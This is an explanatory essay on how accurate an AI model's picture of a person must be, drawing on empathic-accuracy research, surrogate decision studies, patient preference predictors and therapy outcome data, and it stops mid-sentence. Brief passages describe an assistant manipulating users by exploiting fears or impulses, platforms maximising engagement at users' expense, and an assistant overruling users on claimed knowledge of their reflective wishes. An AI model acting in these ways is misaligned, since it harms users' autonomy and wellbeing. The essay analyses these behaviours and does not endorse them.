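# How accurate must an AI's model of a person be to serve them well?

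## What does it mean to model a person accurately?

A user model is an AI assistant's representation of the person it is helping, including what they know, how they feel and what they want. Designers of tutoring software, online shops and film recommenders have built user models for decades, mostly by inferring people's tastes and traits from their behaviour, which Gena (2026) calls profiling in *Mind Modeling*. Conversational assistants use richer models, and the quality of their help depends partly on how accurate those models are. It is hard to say how accurate they need to be, because "accurate" has several meanings and a model can be accurate in one sense but not in another.

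Present-day assistants store part of their user model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all keep notes from one conversation to the next (vegetarian, two children, prefers short answers), and the software gives those notes to the language model when a new conversation starts. Users can usually read and delete them. The rest of the user model is not written down. A language model bases its reply on everything in the conversation so far, including spelling and tone, so someone who types "baby 38.6 is that bad??" will tend to get an answer suited to a worried parent who uses Celsius, though they have stated none of this. That inference doesn't appear on any settings page, and it can be wrong without anyone noticing.

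A user model can be right or wrong about four things: what a person believes, what they feel, what they prefer, and what is good for them, which philosophers call their welfare. Gena gives the example of an assistive robot checking in on an elderly user, who hesitates and does not mention the day's medication. The user may believe they have already taken it, may have forgotten, or may be avoiding the subject. Gena proposes that the robot keep all three possibilities open and ask, though nobody has yet tested this on users. These possibilities mostly concern what the user believes. The user may also dread the side effects (a feeling) and want fewer reminders (a preference). The pill may or may not be doing them any good (welfare), and both the user and the robot could be mistaken about that. A model can be right about one of these things and wrong about another. For example, an assistant can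 know that someone is anxious and still misjudge what they would like done about it.

### Scoring a guess about someone's mind

Psychologists have the longest experience of measuring this sort of thing. Their name for how closely one person's inferences about another's thoughts and feelings match what that other person reports is empathic accuracy, and the usual way of measuring it comes from the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues, who published it in 1990. Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, describe the steps:

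1. Two people talk while a camera records them.
2. Straight afterwards one of them, the target, watches the recording. It pauses at intervals, or wherever the target remembers having had a distinct thought, and the target writes down what they were thinking and feeling.
3. The other person, the perceiver, watches the same recording with the same pauses and writes down a guess at what the target had in mind.
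4. Coders compare each guess with the target's own report and rate the match on a three- or four-point scale.

In a common variation, the perceiver is a stranger who took no part in the conversation, so researchers can give many perceivers the same test.

Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016), in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, ran the procedure with 155 couples, who spent 11 minutes in a laboratory furnished as a living room, discussing something they disagreed about. The recording paused every 90 seconds. Four judges gave each guess 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content, and a perceiver's score was the percentage of possible points earned. With seven pauses, a perceiver could earn up to 14 points for guessing thoughts. A typical score of about 20% was therefore roughly three points, which could come from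 one guess that essentially matched and one that was similar, or from three similar guesses.

Coders must judge how close a guess comes to what the target reported. Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, give the example of a student who reported feeling "BORED!" during a discussion of films. A perceiver who guessed that the student was "kind of interested" scored 0, one who wrote "calm, just listening; no emotion" scored 1, and one who wrote that the student felt uninterested, bored and uncomfortable scored the full 2. Two coders working separately agreed closely on such ratings. The more basic worry is that guesses are scored against the target's own report, and people forget, tidy up their accounts and keep things back. Hall and Schmid Mast told their targets to report only what they distinctly remembered thinking or feeling at the time,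 which helps with forgetting but does little to stop people from tidying up or withholding.

When the possible answers form a fixed list, as when an assistant predicts which of four options someone will choose, researchers don't need coders. They can calculate the hit rate, which is the share of predictions that are exactly right. The hit rate treats all misses alike, so predicting "slightly sad" counts as the same error whether the person is sad or in despair.

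### Tracking and bias

Numerical ratings allow a finer analysis. In *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009) filmed people describing emotional events in their lives. The speakers then watched their own videos and used a slider, from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), to rate how they had felt from moment to moment. Viewers used the same slider to guess the speakers' feelings. The researchers averaged each set of ratings over five-second periods and correlated the two. That correlation measures tracking accuracy, which is whether judgments rise and fall with the person's actual states. It does not measure directional bias, which is whether judgments are too high or too low on average.

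An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Mira rates her mood on the nine-point scale at five moments in a day, and two helpers, Ada and Ben, guess each rating.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Average miss | Correlation with Mira |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | | |
| Ada | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 0 |

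Ada's guesses rise and fall exactly with Mira's mood but are always two points too high. Ben's guesses have no bias, but they don't track her ups and downs. Both have a hit rate of zero. Ben's average miss is smaller, yet Ada's guesses are far more useful for finding which part of the day went badly. Once Ada learns of her bias, she can also subtract two and be exactly right, while no such correction would fix Ben's guesses. Ada's error becomes dangerous when the help depends on a threshold. If Mira needs someone to step in whenever her mood falls below 4, Ada will miss the one moment when it does.

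Tracking can also mean capturing differences between people instead of changes over time. *Understanding the Links Between Perceiving Gratitude and Romantic Relationship Satisfaction* gives an example in which three people rate their partners' gratitude at 4, 5 and 6, while the partners report 5, 6 and 7. The ratings put the partners in the right order, but each is one point too low. An assistant with many users could likewise tell its more anxious users from its calmer ones while underestimating the anxiety of all of them.

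An average bias near zero can also hide opposite errors that cancel out. In *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* (Zoppolat, Overall and colleagues, 2025), 121 Dutch couples discussed a conflict of interests, then rated their own and their partner's anger for every 30 seconds of the video on a seven-point scale. The average bias was indistinguishable from zero, but people who scored low on mindfulness, here the habit of giving a partner one's full attention, overestimated their partner's anger by 0.13 points, and people who scored high underestimated it by 0.18. Participants also showed projection, the tendency to assume that another person feels what one feels oneself. Their guesses followed their own anger more closely than their partner's.

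### The baseline and the ceiling

Suppose a third helper has never met Mira, knows only that people rate their mood at 5 on average, and guesses 5 every time. This helper's guesses miss by 1.2 on average, which is better than Ada's or Ben's, and one in five is exactly right. The accuracy a helper can reach without knowing anything about the individual is the baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without a baseline to compare it with.

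A perceiver can score well on accuracy without understanding the person being judged. In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists ran scores of studies in search of the "good judge" of other people. In 1955 Lee Cronbach objected that a perceiver who knew how common extraversion was in the population could apply that figure blindly to strangers and still look like a good judge. Cronbach hoped researchers would refine their methods, but *Reintegrating the Study of Accuracy Into Social Cognition Research* (Zaki and Ochsner, 2011) recounts that they responded by largely abandoning the subject for more than 25 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* describes other ways to score well without understanding anyone. A perceiver may hold a stereotype that happens to be true, such as that Harvard graduates are self-confident,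 or both parties may habitually tick the middle of the scale.

Stereotypes and averages still carry information, and help based on them is often decent. Comparing an assistant against the baseline shows how much it has gained by knowing this person in particular. For Ickes's procedure, one way to estimate the baseline is to score each guess against a thought the target reported at some other moment. If the guesses score nearly as well against these mismatched thoughts, they captured little that was specific to the moment.

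The upper end of the scale is the self-consistency ceiling, which is how often people repeat their own answers. When people answer the same questions two weeks apart, they change some of their answers because their mood has shifted, they read the question differently, or they never had a settled view. If they repeat 80% of their earlier answers, a model that predicts 80% of those answers correctly is doing about as well as the people themselves and shouldn't be faulted for falling short of 100%.

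The ceiling is a practical yardstick, and a predictor can sometimes exceed it. If someone says yes nine times in ten, independently each time, their answers on two occasions will match only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

The same result can look better or worse depending on how it is scored. Suppose a model predicts 68% of answers correctly, where the baseline of guessing the average answer gets 50% and the ceiling is 80%. Dividing the model's accuracy by the ceiling gives 85%, which sounds close to perfect, but the baseline would score 62.5% the same way. Measured from the baseline, the model gains 18 of the 30 available points, or 60%.

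### Accurate about which wishes?

Judging whether a model of a person is accurate assumes there is a correct answer to compare it with. For feelings, the person's own report is a tolerable standard. For preferences, there are at least three possible standards, and they can conflict: what a person says they want now (their stated preference), what they choose (their revealed preference), and what they would endorse after thinking it over (their reflective preference).

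Much commercial software infers what users want from their choices, because choices are what it can record. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what follows when choices mislead. For example, a host who sees that a party guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill it, when the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. In the paper's mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking side, which decides whether to visit the platform at all and regains control only when the impulse lapses. The platform's only aim is to make its users happy, but it can observe how long they stay, not how much they benefit.

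Four quantities drive the result. Each item is worth v on average to the forward-looking side, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the forward-looking side is still interested, and a probability p that the impulsive side carries on regardless. The authors call p "moreishness". As long as the visit is worth making,

expected items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

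expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. Take videos with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75. With no moreishness (p = 0), the person watches four videos on average and gains 4 units. At p = 0.5 they watch five and gain 3. At p = 0.8 they watch eight and gain nothing, and beyond that point they stop visiting. Even a platform that could predict viewing perfectly at every setting would choose p = 0.8 if it took viewing as its guide to what people want, doubling the time they spend and eliminating their benefit compared with p = 0.

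Moreishness is not always harmful in this model. If the more compelling videos are also better, with v rising steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the person does best at p = 0.5, with a gain of 5. A platform that maximises viewing still goes past this point, to about p = 0.88, where the gain is again zero. Session length rises throughout, so it doesn't show where the benefit peaks.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) discusses an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. For white users in the United States, Feed ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower, and the reverse held for Black users. When asked directly, users said they valued the two groups' posts about equally. They may have said so because people tend to give respectable answers to questions about race. But the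 pattern did not appear in Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, and in a laboratory version time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Both findings fit the explanation that Feed had learned from hurried clicks that its users would not endorse. More data of the same kind would have improved the predictions without fixing this problem.

None of the three targets is clearly best. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking side's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, but they present this as a perspective they adopt, not a result they have proved. *The Inversion Problem* itself grants that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones in situations where people have had practice. Reflective preferences are also the hardest to observe, and an assistant that claims to know them better than the user does could use that claim to justify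 overruling the user. Still, only reflective preferences explain why the guest's empty bowl might be a bad reason to refill it. What people say and what they choose are best treated as evidence of their reflective preferences, and that evidence is stronger when they speak or choose carefully.

As a working definition, an assistant serves a person well when its help advances what they would endorse on reflection, in ways they would accept if they saw how it worked. When it is unclear what they would endorse, the assistant asks, or goes by what they say they want, before relying on a theory of what they really want.

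Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, so this too is a working definition. An assistant manipulates a person when it changes what they believe, want or do by bypassing their judgement, for example by exploiting a fear or an impulse, instead of giving them something they can weigh. It can do this even if its model of the user is correct in every detail.

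## How well do people read one another, and what makes them better at it?

People read one another better than chance but far from perfectly. William Ickes, who devised the usual test of empathic accuracy, gave typical scores in an interview with Bye (2011). On a scale from 0 to 100, two strangers who have just had their first conversation average about 20. Close friends average about 30, and married couples the same or slightly more. Someone who knows only the theme of the conversation and some stereotypes about the other person gets about 5. The practical upper limit seems to be around 60.

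Scores also vary with the task. The men Hinnekens and colleagues tested were no better at reading their partners' thoughts than the strangers Ickes tested, perhaps because the recording stopped at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone had just had a memorable thought.

Ickes offers two reasons why nobody scores near 100. People leave much of what they think unsaid, so the perceiver works from incomplete cues. He also suspects that evolution limited the ability, because someone perfectly aware of everyone's needs might give away what their own children needed, though he says he doesn't know how anyone would test this.

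Words carry most of the information people use to read one another, despite the popular faith in body language. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes studies in which perceivers received only part of a recording. Those who heard the speech without the picture did about as well as those who had both, but those who saw the picture with unintelligible speech did clearly worse. In Hall and Schmid Mast's study, people who read only a transcript scored below listeners but above people who had only the video. An assistant that receives only typed text therefore loses something, but probably less than one might expect.

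Accuracy therefore depends a great deal on whether people say what they are thinking. *Reading Between the Minds* found that most of the variation in scores was between different thoughts of the same person, rather than between good and bad perceivers. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) reports only weak evidence that some people are generally good at reading others. Trying harder helps in some studies and hurts in others. Knowledge of the particular person helps more consistently. Male friends read each other better than strangers did, mainly because of what they knew about each other's lives. Ickes found that feedback on guesses about one person raised accuracy for that person by about 10% in a single session.

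### Imagining and asking

The most common advice for understanding someone is to put yourself in their shoes, which psychologists call perspective taking. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments to test whether it makes people more accurate. They first described some of the tests to 336 online workers. About 68% expected people told to take the other person's perspective to do better than people who weren't, and 16% expected them to do worse.

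In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers in photographs and short videos. Depending on the experiment, they named the emotion in a face or posture, chose the word that best described a pair of eyes, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or decided whether a speaker was lying. The researchers told a randomly chosen group to imagine being the person shown and gave a control group no special instructions. The perspective takers reported trying harder to see things as the other person did and took longer to answer, but they were slightly less accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations. In the first experiment, they identified 17.9 of 24 faces correctly, compared with 19.1 in the control group.

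Photographs of strangers give people little to go on, so the next nine experiments used people who had met. Romantic partners, or strangers who had just introduced themselves, predicted each other's views on topics such as films, jokes, leisure activities and political opinions. Perspective taking did not help here either. It slightly increased the average error, by 0.16 standard deviations, and had no reliable effect on tracking accuracy or the number of exactly correct predictions. A single experiment could easily have misled the researchers, because results varied between samples. In one experiment, partners who took the other's perspective got 6.0 of 21 opinions exactly right, against 4.9 for the control group. With new couples, the perspective takers got 4.0 right and the control group 4.6.

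The last experiment added perspective getting, which here meant asking the other person. One member of each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly their partner would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners answered in ordinary words, which the predictors later had to turn into numbers.

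| What the predictor did | Exactly right, of 20 | Average miss, in points | Correlation with partner's answers | Number they believed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 1.71 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 1.21 | 0.66 | 13.5 |
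| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

Random guessing gets 2.8 of 20 answers right, according to a report on Epley's work in The World (2015), so couples who had been together for an average of ten years beat chance by only about two answers. Asking their partners about the statements added nearly four more correct answers. Even then, predictors got the exact number less than half the time, though they were usually close. They improved only on the statements they had discussed. The researchers had chosen statements with little connection to one another, so hearing one answer gave no clue to the next. Most people's preferences are more closely related than that, so a well-chosen question might teach a partner more in ordinary life. The conversations may also have changed some opinions, since couples who discussed every statement ended up agreeing more than couples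 in the control group.

Combining all 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that perspective taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations. The control groups were also trying to predict someone's mind, so the comparison shows only that an instruction to imagine harder added no accuracy, not that thinking about other people is useless. Perspective taking may still prompt people to use what they know about someone they would otherwise have ignored, and other research finds that it increases sympathy and cooperation. But it adds no new facts, whereas asking the person a question does, whether a spouse or an assistant asks it.

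Sharing someone's situation is another way of getting their perspective. In the five experiments of *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017), people estimated a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the same pictures. Looking at the pictures made them substantially more accurate, but they overrated how well they had done by watching faces. They overestimated how much faces reveal and underestimated how similarly people react to the same thing, even after trying both methods.

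Asking works well, but few people did it thoroughly without prompting in the three studies reported in *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021). In the first, 46 participants predicted how happy another person would be with 30 ways of dividing money, while a chat window for talking to that person filled half the screen. Only 12 asked anything, and they predicted no better than the rest. However, the other person was following a script, and the correct answers were averages from 26 other people, so there was no real individual to find out about. Participants predicted what someone would think various products cost in the second study, and someone's attitudes on a range of topics in the third. Most asked something, but only 23% in the second study and 12.5% in the third asked thoroughly. Those who asked predicted better, but they had chosen to ask and may have been more careful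 people to begin with.

In the third study, confidence discouraged people from asking, and telling them that asking was the best strategy did not help. Custom may also discourage asking. Gift givers tend to believe, mistakenly, that a gift from the recipient's own list will seem less thoughtful.

### Where the errors come from

Eyal and colleagues describe people as starting from their own view when they judge someone else's. Their own view comes to mind quickly, but correcting for the other person's position takes time, attention and motivation, so people who are short of any of these correct too little. In one of their tasks, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. While she is outside, her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each of four containers. She has no reason to look in the red one, yet control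 groups in four experiments gave it average probabilities of 21% to 39%. Perspective taking lowered this to between 17% and 30%, but participants still projected a good deal of their own knowledge onto her.

The participant in that task knows something Vicki doesn't, so projection is bound to be wrong. In daily life it is often a good guess, because people resemble those they live with. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Hoch in which spouses would have predicted each other better by giving their own answers. Suppose a couple agree on 75% of yes-or-no questions. A partner who always projects is right 75% of the time. A partner who tries to be less self-centred, and switches the prediction on a fifth of the questions without knowing which to switch, is right only 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). Correcting for oneself helps only those who know where the other person differs.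 Looking at the same pictures as a stranger also works so well because the viewer is still projecting, but from the stranger's situation.

Much the same is true of stereotypes. Hodges and Kezer asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of nine men from the Middle East. They expected students who relied on stereotypes to do worse, but those students did better, as had perceivers who relied on stereotypes in an earlier study of new mothers. The students' stereotypes were less hostile than expected, and some of the interview questions were about topics tied to them, such as the role of women, which may have made stereotyped guesses more likely to be right. Ickes, by contrast, describes how men who abused their wives tended to believe that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men, which made them worse at telling what a woman was thinking.

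People rarely notice these errors, because their confidence follows familiarity more closely than accuracy. In one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, control participants predicted 21 opinions of a romantic partner or of someone they had just met. They got 4.6 right for partners and 3.4 for strangers, but believed they had got 13.4 and 8.3, so intimacy raised their estimates about four times as much as their actual scores. In the final experiment, the number of answers people thought they had right correlated only weakly (0.15) with the number they did have right. Overconfidence was greatest when people felt they knew the person, and participants who judged photographs of strangers slightly underrated themselves.

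### When a relative has to decide

Medicine provides the best-studied case with real stakes. When patients can no longer make decisions, doctors often turn to a surrogate, who may be a relative or someone the patient named beforehand. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment.

Because a patient in a coma can't confirm a surrogate's answer, researchers ask people who can still speak for themselves what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, and those the patient had chosen were no more accurate than others.

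This figure should be compared with the accuracy of guessing. When the choice is only to accept or refuse a treatment, random guesses would be right half the time, and always guessing the more common answer would do better. If 68% of people would refuse a ventilator in some condition, a stranger who always guessed refusal would be as accurate as the average surrogate.

The average also hides large differences between scenarios. In a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median agreement is 71%, and the middle half of the results fall between 64% and 75%. But in a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft that asked about treatment during permanent confusion, accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the question, so a surrogate who is reliable about one decision may be badly wrong about another.

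Projection appears here too. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners'. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they would themselves. Such predictions can be right, since many couples do agree. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. A surrogate who understands the partner's wishes may still choose differently if the two differ in how much risk they will accept.

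The evidence is mixed on whether discussing these decisions in advance makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found that earlier discussion did not improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* describes research in which discussion made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know" but not reliably more accurate. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study by Sulmasy of 50 pairs, in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. It also reports that surrogates in Matheis-Kraft's study did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher.

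The experiment with couples suggests one explanation. Asking helped partners only with the statements they had discussed, minutes before the test. A family conversation about not wanting to be kept alive by machines, perhaps years earlier, may do little to help a surrogate judge whether the patient would want antibiotics for pneumonia in moderate dementia, though it may still leave the surrogate feeling better informed.

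Patients can also change their minds. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) point out in *Surrogate Decision Making* that a living will, a document that sets out someone's treatment wishes in advance, may cease to reflect those wishes unless the person keeps it up to date. The less settled patients' wishes are, the less of the shortfall in surrogates' accuracy is the surrogates' fault. If patients would repeat 80% of their own answers, surrogates have come 60% of the way from a coin toss to that self-consistency ceiling, but if patients would repeat 90%, surrogates have come only 45% of the way.

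People want more from a surrogate than accuracy. Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 in retirement homes to imagine being either the patient or a relative and rank six ways of making the decision. In both roles, people ranked a surrogate chosen by the patient first, followed by a decision the family reached together, through discussion or a vote. The least popular options were the doctor, the relative appointed by law, and a statistical rule that followed the majority of similar patients. In a second study, of 64 families, chosen surrogates, legally appointed ones and shared family decisions differed little in accuracy, so people could have the family involvement they preferred without losing much accuracy.

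Despite this ranking, patients do care about accuracy. When researchers ask about their goals, most put getting the treatment they would have chosen above sparing their family stress, though they also want their family involved. But many surrogates think the decision is theirs to make, and some go by what they believe is best for the patient.

### Predicting patients' wishes from data

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, a statistical model might do at least as well. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and treatment wishes, and the model would infer an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics objected that even a correct prediction would not respect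 the patient's autonomy, because it would rest on group statistics rather than the patient's own reasons.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing to train a language model further on material by or about the individual patient. Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype when they published *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* in April 2026. They point to a similar system, built with other machine-learning methods by a team that included two of their critics, Starke and Jox. Its accuracy of 70.6% is close to the relatives' 68%, but the figures come from different people answering different questions, so they don't show that the system is more accurate.

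Starke and Jox had argued that a language model could not grasp the personal reasoning behind a patient's wishes, though someone who shared the patient's life might. Other critics worried that trivially rewording the question could change the prediction. Earp and colleagues accept that wording is a problem but reply that human surrogates are also swayed by how a choice is worded, and that the fair test is to compare the available methods on the same scenarios. The data may be a deeper problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States, for example, are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order on file. This partly reflects mistrust of medicine, and a model trained on such records could mistake that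 mistrust for a wish to receive treatment.

Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that people who are still well could use the predictor to draft their own advance directive, then correct whatever it got wrong. This would make the predictor less dependent on guesswork.

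## Do professional helpers who understand their clients better get better results?

Professional helpers are better placed to read people than relatives who have to speak for a patient. A psychotherapist, for example, sees the same client week after week and has practised listening. Researchers also routinely measure whether therapy clients recover, which makes therapy a good place to look for evidence that more accurate understanding leads to better help.

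Therapists who understand their clients better seem to get better results. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and how well the client did. If clients were split into two equal groups by their therapist's empathy, about 59% of those with more empathic therapists would be in the better half of outcomes, against 41% of the others. The link held across schools of therapy and kinds of problem, though its strength varied a good deal between studies.

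Most of these studies measured how empathic the therapist seemed, and few checked whether therapists were right about their clients. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the analysis, gave separate figures for four ways of measuring empathy.

| How researchers measured empathy | Correlation with outcome | Sets of results |
|---|---|---|
| Clients rated how well the therapist understood them | 0.32 | 38 |
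| Observers rated recordings or knew the therapist's work | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapists rated themselves | 0.20 | 11 |
| Researchers compared the therapist's picture of the client with the client's own | 0.08 | 5 |

Only the last figure measures accuracy, and it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 2018 analysis also found that all three kinds of rating predicted outcome better than accuracy did. Clients who feel understood tend to do well, but these studies provide little evidence that accurate understanding is the reason.

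The figure of 0.08 comes from only five sets of results and a crude test. Therapists typically filled in a personality questionnaire or symptom list as they thought the client would, and researchers measured how closely the two sets of answers matched. A therapist could do this well and still miss what upset the client on a given day. By 2011, nobody had used Ickes's procedure, which uses paused recordings, to predict how therapy would turn out.

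On the other hand, 0.32 may be too high. Clients who call their therapist empathic usually also call the therapist genuine and warm, so their ratings partly reflect how much they like the therapist. Some studies also counted satisfaction as an outcome, and clients who like their therapist will naturally report being satisfied. When researchers asked clients what had felt empathic, the clients described a therapist who paid attention to details, didn't judge, and was open to any topic. They found interrupting and looking away unempathic. A helper can do everything these clients found empathic and still misunderstand them, which matters if a machine can learn the same behaviors.

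A client can feel understood while the therapist is missing something important, as in a case Elliott and colleagues describe. Mark had begun having anxiety attacks after a Christmas visit to his parents. When he said he felt lost, his therapist put the feeling into words for him, and he soon grew calmer and more reflective. But for several sessions he kept suggesting that his early life with his parents had something to do with his troubles, and she didn't pursue this because her approach put little emphasis on the past. Once she did, he realised how neglected he had felt as a child, and his anxiety fell over the following sessions. This is only one case, and it was chosen by people who believe in empathy.

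### Accuracy from one session to the next

Newer studies measure accuracy session by session and separate tracking (how closely a therapist's ratings rise and fall with the client's) from bias (whether the therapist's ratings are generally too high or too low). In *Therapist-Client Agreement in Assessments of Clients' Functioning* (2016), 384 clients and their 77 therapists rated the client's functioning at every session. The therapists' ratings tended to track the clients' and, on average, showed no bias. Clients whose therapists tracked them more closely had better outcomes, while bias made no difference.

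Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions*, followed 93 clients of 62 therapists at a university. Clients reported their symptoms before each session. Afterwards they rated the emotions they had felt during it, and the therapists guessed those ratings. The therapists tracked both positive and negative emotions, the negative ones more accurately. They overestimated negative emotions and underestimated positive ones, and their guesses were biased towards the emotions they had felt themselves. When therapists misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client tended to report more symptoms at the next session.

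In a third study, *Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?* (2023), 81 clients of 50 therapists rated the quality of each session. Here, accuracy about negative emotions was associated with better ratings, while accuracy about positive ones made no difference. The two studies used different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other, but neither confirms the other's finding. The 2023 study also found that the benefit of accuracy was greater when therapists used more exploratory techniques, which help clients look further into what they feel. The amount of directive technique, such as giving advice or exercises, didn't change the benefit.

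Therapists learn to tell clients what they understand about them through empathic reflections, in which they say back what they take the client to mean or feel. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found a correlation of 0.02 between the use of reflections and signs of success, whether in the client's next words, after the session or at the end of therapy. Ambitious reflections, which guess at something the client has not said, did no better than simple ones. The researchers entered a zero whenever a study reported only that its result was not significant, which pulls the average down a little, but even the kinds of reflection that did best had small and uncertain effects.

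These studies counted reflections without judging their quality, so the effects of accurate and inaccurate ones may have cancelled out. Elliott and colleagues give an example of each from one client, Paula. In an early session, her therapist guessed at the self-criticism behind her feelings of failure. Paula fell silent, sighed, stayed silent for almost nine more seconds and then said no. Near the end of therapy, Paula worried about how to stand up for herself without becoming too aggressive, and the therapist summed up the balance she was looking for. Paula agreed at once, talking over the therapist. Elliott and colleagues use such transcripts mostly to advise therapists on correcting misunderstandings. They say therapists should treat hesitation or lukewarm agreement as a sign that they have missed something, acknowledge it and try again. They also advise therapists to be more tentative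 the further a guess goes beyond what the client has said.

### Does understanding cause improvement?

All the results so far are correlations, and there are good reasons to expect them even if understanding clients doesn't improve results. Open and articulate clients are easier to understand and may also be easier to treat. Elliott and colleagues cite early studies in which therapists showed more empathy to clients who were brighter and less disturbed. According to the news site Mad in America, their 2018 paper suggests that empathy may be at least as much a property of the client as of the therapist. Clients who are getting better may also give their therapist some of the credit and rate them as more understanding.

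Tracking accuracy is also a flawed measure, because it could predict outcome very well even if therapists understood none of their clients. If a therapist rated every client slightly higher each week, whatever happened in the session, those ratings would correlate almost perfectly with the ratings of clients who steadily improved, and almost perfectly negatively with those of clients who steadily got worse. Real therapists notice more than this, but any optimism about progress will make them look more accurate with clients who do well, unless researchers first remove the overall trend.

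The order of events is clearer in the finding about positive emotions, where the misjudgement came before the symptoms. But the finding could also arise because a client heading into a bad week is both harder to read and likely to report more symptoms.

A therapist's accuracy and apparent empathy may also increase each other. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* used language models to rate 1,573 sessions and found that when therapists showed more empathy, clients disclosed slightly more in their next turn. Clients who disclose more are easier to understand, so seeming understanding may help a therapist become accurate.

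The usual remedy is to assign people at random, but Elliott and colleagues point out that it is unethical to send clients to therapists known to lack empathy. Researchers can instead give some therapists, chosen at random, information that others don't get.

### Telling therapists how their clients are doing

Therapists are poor at noticing when therapy is going wrong. Hannan and colleagues tested this in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), and Lambert describes the study in detail in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015). Over three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 experienced therapists predicted after each session whether the client would end therapy worse off than at the start. They knew that they were competing against a statistical method and that about 8% of clients get worse. Of the 550 clients, 40 got worse. The therapists predicted that three would,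 and only one of those predictions, made by a trainee, was correct.

For the statistical method, clients spent about five minutes before each session filling in a questionnaire on how often they had had 45 symptoms, feelings and difficulties in the past week. A computer compared their answers with the progress of earlier clients who had started at a similar level. Lambert, one of the study's authors, reports that this method identified 36 of the 40. According to the study's own summary, it identified all 40, 85% of them by the third session.

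A simple hit rate would have hidden the therapists' failure. Lambert says elsewhere that 20% to 40% of clients go off track at some point, depending on the clinic. If the method raised an alarm for 20% of the 550, the results would compare like this:

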